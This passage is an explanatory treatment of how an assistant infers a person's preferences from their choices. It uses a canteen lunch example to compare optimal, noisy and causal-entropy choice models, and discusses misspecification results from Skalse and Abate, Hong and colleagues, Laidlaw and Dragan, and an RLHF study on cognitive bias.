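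Shuffling the meals doesn't distinguish habit from preference, because someone who picks A out of habit can look for it wherever it is. The canteen could instead stop serving A for a few weeks. When A comes back, someone who prefers it has a reason to return to it, while someone who picked it out of habit has a new meal to repeat. The test isn't perfect, because seeing A again might also revive the old habit.

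### Ties that carry a message

A person who knows an assistant is watching may consider the assistant when choosing between equally good actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. Only the person knows which shape they want. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more, starting with the person. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs both at the side.

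A robot that assumes random tie-breaking reasons as the observer in the canteen does. Someone who wants the squat shape has to put their block at the side, whereas someone who wants the L does so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability $b$ that the person wants the squat shape, seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b = 0.2$ this is only 1/3. The robot still infers that the person wants the L and puts the last block on top. If the person had put their own block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, which also makes an L. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, someone who wants the squat shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise it, because the formula already describes what noisy choice approaches as the noise disappears.

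Someone who wants the L can help by not choosing at random. Suppose they expect the robot to reason as above and to make an occasional error. The robot is surer of the L after a block on top than after one at the side, so it is less likely to make the wrong move. The person therefore puts their block on top. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as proof that the person wants the squat shape, whatever it believed at the start. The person gave up 0.02 to teach the robot in the earlier example with paperclips and staples, but gives up nothing here because both ways of starting the L are equally good. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning leads to the best strategies the pair could have in games where the person can signal every goal this way without giving anything up.

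A robot that expects to be taught can also be wrong about the person. With $b = 0.2$, a robot that assumes random tie-breaking always builds the L, which is the wrong shape 20 per cent of the time. A robot that expects a signal always builds the right shape if people are signalling. But if they break ties at random, it misreads half of those who want the L and builds the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time.

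Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern about sensitivity to assumptions. They reply that such a robot, even when its model of the person is inaccurate, responds more to what the person does and so gives them more control over the result. That is an advantage for someone who has learned how the robot will interpret each move, but someone who wants an L and doesn't know that the order matters will still get the squat shape half the time.

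## Reasons for assuming optimal choice, and what a single mistake does

Random tie-breaking gives a sensible answer about the ten lunches because the person in that example never makes a mistake. But Skalse and Abate say that assuming optimal choice is often unrealistic, since real people make mistakes and have limited information and mental resources. Optimal choice is still one of the three standard models, and an observer can give good reasons for using it.

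### The case for optimal choice

For some people and tasks, the assumption is close to the truth. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to assume that people picking their favourite photos from a display know everything relevant to the choice. They also consider an expert parking a car a suitable subject for IRL, because a computer can record the driver's actions and a simulator can supply the transition function. A practised driver also seldom turns the wheel the wrong way.

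But even rare mistakes become likely over a long record. An expert who gets each decision right with probability 0.999 has a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error. How easy a choice is also depends on what the person wants. Choosing between A and D is easy for someone who values them at 10 and 1, but someone who values them at 5.01 and 5 could easily pick D by mistake. So the observer can't restrict the inference to easy choices without already knowing something about the person's utilities.

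Assuming optimal choice is also simple and transparent. In the canteen, the observer only has to estimate the utilities, whereas under noisy choice the observer also needs a figure for how noisy the person is. If the result looks wrong, anyone can work through the record by hand and find the lunch responsible. This simplicity is partly due to the example, because once today's choice affects tomorrow, the observer also has to specify a discount factor and a transition function, and may get them wrong.

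If the observer only wants to reproduce the person's behaviour, assuming optimal choice may be good enough. An assistant that only has to order what the person would have ordered can use any utility function that ranks A highest, however badly it ranks the other meals. This works as long as the record contains no mistakes.

Perhaps the best argument for the assumption is that every alternative requires the observer to assume something else about the person. An observer who allows for mistakes must state how often they happen and which are likely, and behaviour alone may not reveal either. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Without such an account, an observer might prefer not to guess what mistakes the person makes.

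Assuming that a person never errs is a bolder guess than assuming that they err less than one time in twenty. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the effect of assuming the wrong model of choice, using simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. It compared an observer who knew the kind of irrationality with one who always assumed noisy choice. Using the wrong model reduced the accuracy of the inferred utilities far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because a reward at the top is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy choice concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Assuming strictly optimal choice would make this error worse, because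 it rules out the possibility that the person took an inferior path.

### One lunch of B

Suppose the person in the canteen has utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 for A, B, C and D, and takes A for nine days. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the 15 groups of joint favourites is now 99.4 per cent sure that A alone is best. On the tenth day the person is talking to a friend and picks up B by mistake.

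That one mistake gives the truth a likelihood of zero:

$$P(\text{nine A, one B} \mid \text{A alone is best}) = 1^9 \cdot 0 = 0$$

Only groups that contain both A and B remain possible, and the observer is now 97 per cent sure that A and B tie for best. Going back to A doesn't correct this inference. After another 90 lunches of A the observer is almost certain of the tie, because the extra lunches count against C and D but can no longer count against B.

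Now suppose the person takes A for seven days and then takes B, C and D once each, all by mistake. After the seventh day, the observer thinks the chance that the person is indifferent is about 1 in 17,000. Three days later it is the only possibility left. Any utility function that ranks one meal below another gives at least one of these lunches a probability of zero, so only the constant utility survives. (This leaves aside utility functions that reward the exact schedule.)

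Random tie-breaking excludes constant utilities only if the person never makes a mistake. It makes a constant utility less likely than the other utility functions that fit the record, which doesn't help if mistakes have already ruled out those other functions. Collecting more data then makes the problem worse. The table is for a person who prefers A but on one day in fifty mistakenly chooses B, C or D with equal probability.

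| Days observed | Chance of no mistakes so far | Chance that only a constant utility fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 13% | 11% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 53% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 90% |

This person takes A on 98 per cent of days. An observer who watched them for two working years would probably conclude that they don't care what they eat.

An assistant that acted on these conclusions would serve the person badly. If it believed that A and B were tied and chose between them at random, its orders would be worth 8.5 on average instead of 10. If it believed that all four meals were tied, its orders would be worth 5.5. It would also imitate the person poorly. It would expect them to take A half the time under the inferred tie, when they took it on nine days out of ten, and a quarter of the time under the constant utility, when they took it on seven. Counting past choices would predict the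 next lunch better.

A careful observer might suspect that the behavioural model is false. If A and B really tied, one of them would fill at least nine lunches out of ten only about 2 per cent of the time. An indifferent person would choose the same meal seven or more times about 1.4 per cent of the time. But this check can't identify a better utility function, because there isn't one under this model.

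If the observer rules out ties in advance, no utility function fits nine lunches of A and one of B, so the inference stops and the failure is obvious. That may be more useful than a confident wrong answer, but a single mistake still makes the method useless.

### What it means to tolerate no misspecification

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this result. Let $o^*(R)$ be the set of optimal actions in each state under the reward function $R$, which is what an observer expects to see from someone who breaks ties at random, if the observer ignores the exact proportions. Let $g(R)$ be the set of actions that a person with that reward function really takes. The observer finds some reward function $R'$ that accounts for the behaviour, so that $o^*(R') = g(R)$. In Skalse and Abate's sense, the observer's model is robust to this misspecification if it meets four conditions:

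- The model can account for every pattern of behaviour that $g$ produces.
- Any $R'$ that accounts for the behaviour has the same optimal actions as the true $R$.
- The observer would also find the right optimal actions if the model were correct.
- The model is in fact wrong, meaning that $g$ differs from $o^*$ for at least one reward function.

Their Theorem 58 states that no $g$ satisfies these conditions. The reason is short. If $R'$ accounts for the behaviour, then $o^*(R') = g(R)$. If $R'$ also has the right optimal actions, then $o^*(R') = o^*(R)$. Together these give

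$$g(R) = o^*(R)$$

If this holds for every $R$, the person behaves exactly as the model predicts, so the model is not misspecified. In the canteen, the observer infers that the meals a person takes are exactly that person's best meals. Someone who takes A and B will appear to have them as joint favourites, whether or not they do.

The theorem also covers people who settle ties in some other fixed way, such as alphabetically, for whom the model fails even without mistakes.

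The theorem establishes something weaker than "tolerates no misspecification" suggests. The definition treats all errors alike, so an observer who treats meals worth 9.99 and 10 as equally good fails just as badly as one who confuses A with D. The observer also has to succeed for every possible reward function, including ones that no human has. So the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how much harm a typical mistake does. The definition can be met, though, since noisy choice meets it for many kinds of error.

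Skalse and Abate also tried a graded definition, which lets the inferred reward function differ from the true one by a permitted amount. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* shows that if this amount is small enough, the assumption of optimal choice again tolerates no departure from it, except when there is just one state with two actions. But this result has little to do with mistakes, because two diners who both take A but rank the other meals differently already have reward functions too far apart to meet the standard.

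### Slight errors about the future

An observer who correctly assumes that a person chooses optimally can still infer the wrong reward function if the observer's discount factor or transition function is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure this error with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are exact opposites. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, and the person's actions affect what happens next, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true if the observer is wrong about the transition function. Both results also apply to noisy and causal-entropy choice.

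The case of the queasy diner, who always eats B, shows how this can happen. The person's true discount factor is 0.9, and the true rewards are 10 for A, 0 for a queasy day and 7 for B. Suppose the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.91 and infers that A gives 374 and a queasy day gives −400. These rewards fit the behaviour, because they make A followed by a queasy day worth $374 - 0.91 \cdot 400 = 10$, the same as under the true rewards and less than the 13.37 from eating B twice. With the true discount factor, however, the inferred rewards make A followed by a queasy day worth $374 - 0.9 \cdot 400 = 14$, which is more than the 13.3 from eating B twice. An assistant that used the inferred rewards with the true discount factor would serve A whenever the person was hungry and leave them queasy every other day.

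This is potential shaping again. If the discount factor is wrong, the increase in A's reward and the decrease in the queasy day's reward don't quite cancel, and the remainder grows with the amount of reward moved.

A small error in the observer's beliefs about the cook can have a similar effect. Suppose A is worth 10 when properly cooked and 0 when burnt, and the cook burns it 21 per cent of the time. A is then worth 7.9 on average, so the person prefers it to B. The observer believes that the cook burns it 20 per cent of the time, and infers that a good A is worth 30 and a burnt one −80. At the believed rate, these values make A worth $0.8 \cdot 30 - 0.2 \cdot 80 = 8$, which fits the person's choice. At the true rate, they make A worth $0.79 \cdot 30 - 0.21 \cdot 80 = 6.9$, and B would be the better order.

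Skalse and Abate's own example is more extreme. An agent moves around a grid where each step may slip to either diagonal, so an attempt to go right can end up to the right, above right or below right. Two different reward functions both favour going right here, but if the steps stop slipping, one still favours going right and the other favours going left.

A reader may object that nobody would infer a value of −400 for a queasy day. Skalse and Abate considered whether assumptions about rewards could prevent such errors. The observer must both know that the person's true rewards are ordinary and refuse to infer strange ones, because every reward function has strange counterparts that explain the same behaviour.

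In the canteen, ruling out extreme rewards would help a great deal. If the observer rules out any reward above 20, a discount error of 0.01 can make A look at most 0.11 better than it should, far too little to overturn B's lead of 3.3. But a larger discount error can mislead an assistant with less extreme rewards. If the person's discount factor were 0.8 and the observer assumed 0.9, values of 34.3 for A and −27 for a queasy day would be enough. Such errors are hard to avoid because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly large range.

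Other restrictions can also help. The theorem about transition functions no longer applies if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next. The observer would then assign the same value to choosing A whether it turns out good or burnt. The theorem about discounting no longer applies if only one transition carries a reward. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if they are true of the person, and that the model may remain fragile even then.

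### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also show that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Under those conditions, reducing the model's error lowers the bound on the reward error, so better models of people are worth having even if they are never perfect. They tested their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

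One of the conditions is that a single reward function fits the data best. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the logarithm of the likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. A small change in the data can then change the best-fitting reward function only slightly.

The conditions don't hold for optimal choice with random tie-breaking. After ten lunches of A, every utility function that puts A alone on top has a likelihood of 1, so no single function fits best. The likelihood drops abruptly to 1/1,024 if A ties with one other meal for the top, and to zero if another meal is better than A. A single lunch of B would then reduce the likelihood of every function that puts A alone on top to zero. So even if Hong and colleagues are right about other models, their guarantee gives no reason to trust this one.

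Skalse and Abate object that the conditions may rarely hold for other models either. In most real cases, several reward functions fit the data equally well. They call strong log-concavity opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether to expect it in typical circumstances.

They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the error in the reward by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 represent the same preferences as 20, 14, 8 and 2, but the distance between them is 12.9. Utilities of 0.10, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01 and their negatives represent opposite preferences, but the distance is only 0.26. A bound on this distance therefore doesn't ensure that an assistant would act well. An observer could avoid both problems in the canteen by fixing the scale of the utilities before measuring. In problems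 with several steps, reward functions that lead to the same choices could still differ by potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate's measure removes this difference as well.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong when nothing restricts the reward functions or how the person departs from the model, while Hong and colleagues describe conditions that would prevent it. Anyone who relies on the proportional bound would need evidence that their problem meets those conditions.

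### Good predictions from a wrong model

Steinhardt and Evans explain why testing a behavioural model's predictions may not reveal that the model is bad. If a method learns only from its prediction errors, good predictions provide no signal to correct a mistaken estimate of what people want.

They list several things an observer might get wrong about a person, including the actions open to them, the information they have and their long-term plans. Any of these errors can mislead the observer, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, suppose B has always sold out by the time the person reaches the canteen, so they take A every day because it is the best meal left. An observer who believes that B was available will predict every lunch correctly but wrongly conclude that the person prefers A to B.

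Steinhardt and Evans also describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to know how much she values having it done. Because finishing early is slightly better, someone who chose optimally would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last possible day.

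For the first eight days, Alice behaves exactly as she would if she didn't care about the task. Steinhardt and Evans inferred its value to her using a model in which she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very confident estimate that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because noise was now the model's explanation for the whole record. If she chose optimally without noise, no value of the task would fit what she did. A model that allowed for procrastination never gave a confident estimate that she didn't care.

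In the example of the 99 days of boring work, a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is 99 per cent accurate. A model that includes the goal on the hundredth day could beat that, but only if it also has the details of the plan right. If small errors in those details make it mispredict two days, its accuracy falls to 98 per cent, and an observer who goes by accuracy will choose the model with the wrong values.

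One reply is that real behaviour contains more clues than this. Someone who studies for an exam goes about it differently from someone who studies for fun, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but give a historical case where similar reasoning failed. Linguistic theory suggested that models of language should represent sentences as trees, but models that treated text as little more than a chain of words predicted the next word better.

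They suggest that it may help to identify the predictions most closely connected to the reward and concentrate on getting those right. In the 99-day example, this would mean judging the models mainly by their predictions for day 100, when the person reaches the goal. But an observer who doesn't yet know what the person wants may not know which day that is.

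## Replacing optimal choice with noisy choice

Noisy choice keeps one lunch of B from ruining the inference, because it treats mistakes as possible and expensive ones as rarer than cheap ones. A person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the optimal value of an action, as before. The rationality parameter $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly choices follow utility. Only differences in value matter, because the odds of choosing A over B are $\exp(\beta[Q^*(A) - Q^*(B)])$.

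In the canteen, A, B, C and D have utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.231, a utility gap of 3 makes the person twice as likely to choose the better option, so they choose A, B, C and D in the proportions 8:4:2:1 and eat A on 53 per cent of days. If $\beta$ is 1, they eat A on 95 per cent of days, and someone eating there every day would choose D about once in 23 years.

According to *Human irrationality*, this is the most popular model of random error in reward inference. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to explain how people place bets and look at adverts.

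### Choosing when thinking is costly

The exponential form follows from one particular account of why people make mistakes. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a person who starts with some inclination towards each option, $P_0(x)$, and ends with choice probabilities $P(x)$ after thinking. Thinking has a cost, which grows with the distance between the two. The person maximises

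$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The first term is expected utility. The second is the information cost, and $1/\beta$ is its price. To find the best $P$, define

$$\hat P(x) = \frac{P_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x P_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\hat P(x)}$$

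The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when $P = \hat P$, so $\hat P$ is the best the person can do. If they start out equally inclined to every option, $P_0$ cancels and $\hat P$ is the noisy-choice formula.

With $\beta$ at 0.231, each bit of information used in choosing subtracts 3 units of utility. Always choosing A from four equally likely meals takes two bits, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4. Picking a meal blindly uses no information and yields 5.5 on average. The noisy chooser gets 7.8 on average and uses 0.36 bits, a deduction of 1.08. That leaves 6.72, more than any other way of choosing.

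A person can behave this way without doing this calculation. Ortega and colleagues give a search procedure that produces the same probabilities. The person considers a meal at random, accepts it with probability $\exp(\beta[U(x) - 10])$, where 10 is the utility of the best meal, and otherwise considers another. They accept A whenever it comes up, B half the time, C a quarter of the time and D an eighth of the time. On average, they consider about two meals before choosing.

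This derivation is only as convincing as its measure of the effort of deciding. Ortega and colleagues point out that, for any behaviour, one can construct an objective that it maximises. They also assume that one number can capture all the limits on a person's thinking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which noisy choice is the most random pattern of behaviour that matches certain features of what the observer has seen. This is a reason to be cautious about what the observer knows, but it gives no evidence about how people make mistakes.

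### The limits of the rationality parameter

When $\beta$ is 0, every exponential equals 1, so the person chooses each meal with probability 1/4, regardless of their preferences. As $\beta$ grows, the odds of the best meal over any worse one grow without bound. Two meals with the same utility have equal probability at every value of $\beta$. Noisy choice therefore becomes optimal choice with random tie-breaking as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

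A person splits their choices evenly between tied options only if they start out equally inclined to each. Suppose habit inclines them to meal A with probability 0.7 and to each of the other meals, including B, with probability 0.1. If A and B are equally good, the person still takes A seven times as often as B, even when thinking takes almost no effort. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as the starting policy with the suboptimal actions filtered out.

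### Why causal entropy can favour one of two equal options

Noisy choice has an odd feature when decisions follow one another. $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the person chooses optimally from then on, but the same model implies that they won't. The causal-entropy model removes this inconsistency by including the randomness in the plan. The person maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

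where $H$ is the entropy of the choice in each state. It is zero if the person is certain what to do and $\log n$ if they choose evenly among $n$ actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The choice probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$, where

$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right]$$

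The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the definition of $Q^*$. This logarithm is larger when the next state offers several good actions than when it offers one. In the original canteen, where what the person eats doesn't affect the next day, the model is the same as noisy choice with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

The two models make different predictions when one option leads to more good choices later. Suppose a person must join one of two canteens for good. Each day, the first has one meal worth 10 on its menu and the second has two, and everything else on both menus is much worse. Joining either is optimal, so under noisy choice the person joins each with probability 1/2. Under causal entropy, the second canteen brings an extra bonus of $\alpha \log 2$ every day from tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, these add up to $9\alpha\log 2$. Dividing by $\alpha$ and taking the exponential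 gives odds of $2^9$, or 512 to 1, in favour of the second canteen.

Since $\alpha$ cancels out, these odds stay the same as the bonus shrinks towards zero. An observer who expected random tie-breaking would conclude that the second canteen had better food. Jhaveri and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated problem with three states, where the learned policy converged on one of two equally good actions as the weight on entropy fell. They also proved that the even split returns if the person evaluates the future with a second weight that shrinks faster than the one used for choosing, such as $\alpha^2$ alongside $\alpha$. For the two canteens, the odds would then be $2^{9\alpha}$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

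### The mistaken lunches again

Noisy choice makes it possible to recover the person's preference for A from a record that contains mistakes. Suppose A is one unit better than the other three meals, which are equally good. The odds of A over any one of the others are then $e^\beta$, and nine lunches of A and one of B have a likelihood of

$$\frac{(e^\beta)^9}{(e^\beta + 3)^{10}}$$

If A alone is best, the likelihood is highest, at about 0.0129, when $e^\beta = 27$. The person then takes A nine times in ten and each other meal one time in thirty. If A and B tie for best, the likelihood is at most 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, because noise only takes probability away from both. The observer should therefore favour A alone by about 13 to 1, even though the single lunch of B ruled out that possibility under optimal choice.

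Under optimal choice, only a constant utility could explain seven lunches of A and one each of B, C and D. Under noisy choice, a preference for A fits best at $e^\beta = 7$, where the likelihood of these lunches is $0.7^7 \cdot 0.1^3$, or about 0.000082. With a constant utility, the likelihood is 0.00000095 whatever $\beta$ is, so the preference for A makes these lunches about 86 times as likely.

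An observer can average over the possible amounts of noise instead of choosing the best $\beta$ after seeing the record, which may seem unfair because constant utility has nothing to adjust. Suppose every rate at which the person might take a favourite meal, from chance up to always, is equally likely beforehand. The odds are then 39 to 1 against constant utility for the second record and 23 to 1 against the tie for the first, where the tie also has to allow for noise.

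With noisy choice, more lunches help distinguish a preference for A from a tie. If the person eats A on another 90 days after the one lunch of B, the best-fitting model in which A alone is optimal makes the choices about $10^{27}$ times as likely as a tie does.

The observer still needs a prior. If each meal can have its own utility, the utilities that best fit nine lunches of A and one of B imply that the person chooses B one time in ten and never chooses C or D. This fit has a likelihood of 0.039, three times that of the simpler explanation. But an observer who accepted it would conclude from one absent-minded lunch that B is far better than C and D.

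### What mistakes reveal about strength of preference

Under optimal choice, ten lunches of A were equally good evidence for a strong preference and a faint one. Under noisy choice, the frequency of mistakes separates the two:

$$\beta\,[U(A) - U(B)] = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If an observer sees the four meals chosen in proportions of 8:4:2:1 over a long period, they can infer that each meal is better than the next by the same amount, $\log 2$ divided by $\beta$. The observer has then learned the order of the meals and the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between them without changing the menu or offering a lottery.

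Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the discount factor, the transition function, $\beta$ and the exact probability of every action. Under this assumption, their Theorem 45 states that two reward functions produce the same noisy choices if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, or by both. The earlier examples of the queasy day and the burnt meal illustrate these two changes. Theorem 46 gives the same result for causal entropy. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched the person, so the observer learns the whole ranking, whereas optimal choice reveals with certainty only which policies are at the top.

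The condition that the observer knows the exact probabilities is hard to meet. With $\beta$ at 1, an observer might wait decades to see the person choose D, and could hardly tell how much worse D is than C. The inferred distances also depend on the exponential form the observer has assumed.

The observer usually doesn't know $\beta$ either, and cannot infer it from the choices, because the formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and utility. Utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 with $\beta$ at 0.231 produce the same lunch choices as utilities of 100, 70, 40 and 10 with $\beta$ at 0.0231. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Knowing how much the person values being allowed to choose would not determine $\beta$ either. Utilities of 8.36, 6.86, 5.36 and 3.86 with twice the original $\beta$ give the same choices and, by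 a formula of Ortega and colleagues, the same value of 6.72 after subtracting the effort of thinking.

This ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that orders one person's lunch, since it is only a choice of units. But if two people want the last tray of A, the assistant needs to know who wants it more. It can infer this from their mistake rates only if it knows how careful each of them is.

### Which wrong models still give the right answer

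Real people don't follow the exponential formula exactly, so it matters how far they can depart from it before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 56 gives the conditions under which an observer who assumes noisy choice will still find the optimal actions. The person must take every action with positive probability, and the actions they take most often in each state must be exactly the optimal ones. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. By the same standard, an observer who assumes optimal choice is guaranteed to find the optimal actions only if the person chooses exactly as assumed.

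For example, someone might take A on 85 per cent of days and split the rest evenly among B, C and D, however much those three differ in quality. This doesn't fit the formula, but the observer would correctly infer that A is best. Skalse and Abate add that an action with zero probability should cause little trouble in practice, because most sensible algorithms would treat it as just rare.

This condition still assumes a form of random tie-breaking. If A and B are equally good but the person takes A more often out of habit, B is optimal but not among the most frequent actions, and the observer will infer that A is better. An assistant that then always served A would do no harm. People who follow the causal-entropy model can also violate the condition, since they may take a worse action more often than the best one if the worse action leads to more good choices later.

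Recovering the whole ranking of policies is harder. According to Theorem 57, an observer who assumes noisy choice with the wrong $\beta$ will still get the ranking right, even if the person's true $\beta$ depends on what they want. Any other error in the model can make the inferred ranking wrong. In the example of the person who takes A on 85 per cent of days, the observer would infer that B, C and D are equally good. If A sold out, an assistant relying on that inference might serve D.

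### Mistakes that repeat

Requiring the best action to be the most frequent one rules out a common kind of error, in which a person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the person would enjoy lunch C most, at 10, but eats A, worth 7, every day out of habit. If B and D are worth 4 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of choosing A is about 5 per cent for one lunch and about 6 in 100 trillion for ten in a row. An observer who treats each lunch as an independent choice will therefore conclude that the person prefers A, and will grow more confident each time the person repeats the mistake.

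*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives a similar example. A person has three routes to work and takes the same longer route four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person wants the shortest walk, noisy choice predicts that the person will probably take the shortest route on the fifth day. The earlier choices don't change this prediction, although most onlookers would expect the person to take the same longer route again.

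Researchers tested the noisy-choice model on records of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They knew the objective and used the model to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens tested, its predictions were no better than random guessing. In some situations that recurred during a game, the player made the same poor move each time, while the model kept predicting a different one.

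Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. The person in effect draws a policy once and keeps to it, so early actions reveal which policy it is. Within a game of less than three minutes, this model predicted players' actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's play in the same kitchen.

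In the canteen, a model of this kind would make the observer much less confident. In the extreme case, people settle on one meal and never change, and seven in ten settle on their favourite. If each meal was equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, the probability that A is the favourite is 0.7 after one lunch of A and still 0.7 after ten. The observer no longer mistakes habit for overwhelming evidence of preference, but also learns nothing from choices after the first.

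Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether their model infers rewards better. They argue that if a model of noisy choice can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. This is too strong in general because, by Theorem 56, a model can predict badly and still identify the best actions. But the theorem doesn't cover players who repeatedly favour a poor move over the best one.

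### When carefulness varies

A person may also be more careful at some times than at others. Suppose they like A equally every day but take it 90 per cent of the time from Monday to Thursday and 70 per cent of the time on Fridays, when they are tired. They split their remaining choices evenly among the other meals. An observer who uses the same $\beta$ every day will infer that A's advantage is 41 per cent smaller on Fridays. The observer would then rank A on Monday and B on Friday above B on Monday and A on Friday, although the person likes both plans equally. Theorem 57 doesn't apply here because it requires one $\beta$ for all states.

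*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single parameter with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state, so the probability of a sequence of states is proportional to $\exp\big(\sum_s \beta(s)R(s)\big)$. Observing only one person, we cannot tell whether they are careless in a state or the state matters little to them. Lerner therefore proposes studying several people who share an objective and attributing the differences between them to differences in carefulness. A state that makes everyone equally careless could still be mistaken for an unimportant one.

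The plan was to use Overcooked records from 88 people on eight tasks, with up to eight runs of 397 steps per person, and to compare the method's predictions with those of ordinary noisy choice and of Laidlaw and Dragan's model. Lerner reports that these experiments did not take place. The only result comes from a simple grid, where the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model. This suggests that the mathematics is consistent but provides no evidence about people.

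Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary $\beta$ with each judgement a person makes. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers from these comparisons. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, noisy choice gives the probability that a person prefers the first answer as $1/(1+e^{-\beta(r_1-r_2)})$. Developers usually fix $\beta$ for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and set

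$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

so that $\beta$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $D$ rises past a threshold $\theta$. The number $k$ sets how sharply it falls. They judge the preferred answer, and not just the question, because someone with statistical training may answer a misleading question correctly, and that response is worth keeping.

They tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to provoke cognitive biases. Each case had one sound answer and one biased answer. The human judgements were simulated, usually with the biased answer preferred three times as often as the sound one. Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time on 2,900 test questions. The table shows the results after training.

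| Biased preferences per sound preference | Sound answers with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Sound answers with varying $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When preferences for the biased answer outnumbered those for the sound one three to one, other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better, and neither did random ones. The formula predicts this for fixed values, because the biased answer then scores higher by $(\log 3)/\beta$, and changing $\beta$ changes only the size of that gap. If $\beta$ varies, the sound answer to a single question scores higher only if preferences for it have more than three times the $\beta$ of preferences for the biased one.

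The improvement therefore depends on how accurately the language model judges bias. For the 21 kinds of bias where its accuracy was above 85 per cent, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with fixed $\beta$. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the share rose by at most one point. The method also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to reverse the model's verdicts where they were usually wrong. On a smaller set with 21 test questions, the method reached 49.2 per cent, against about 10 per cent with fixed $\beta$, but its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

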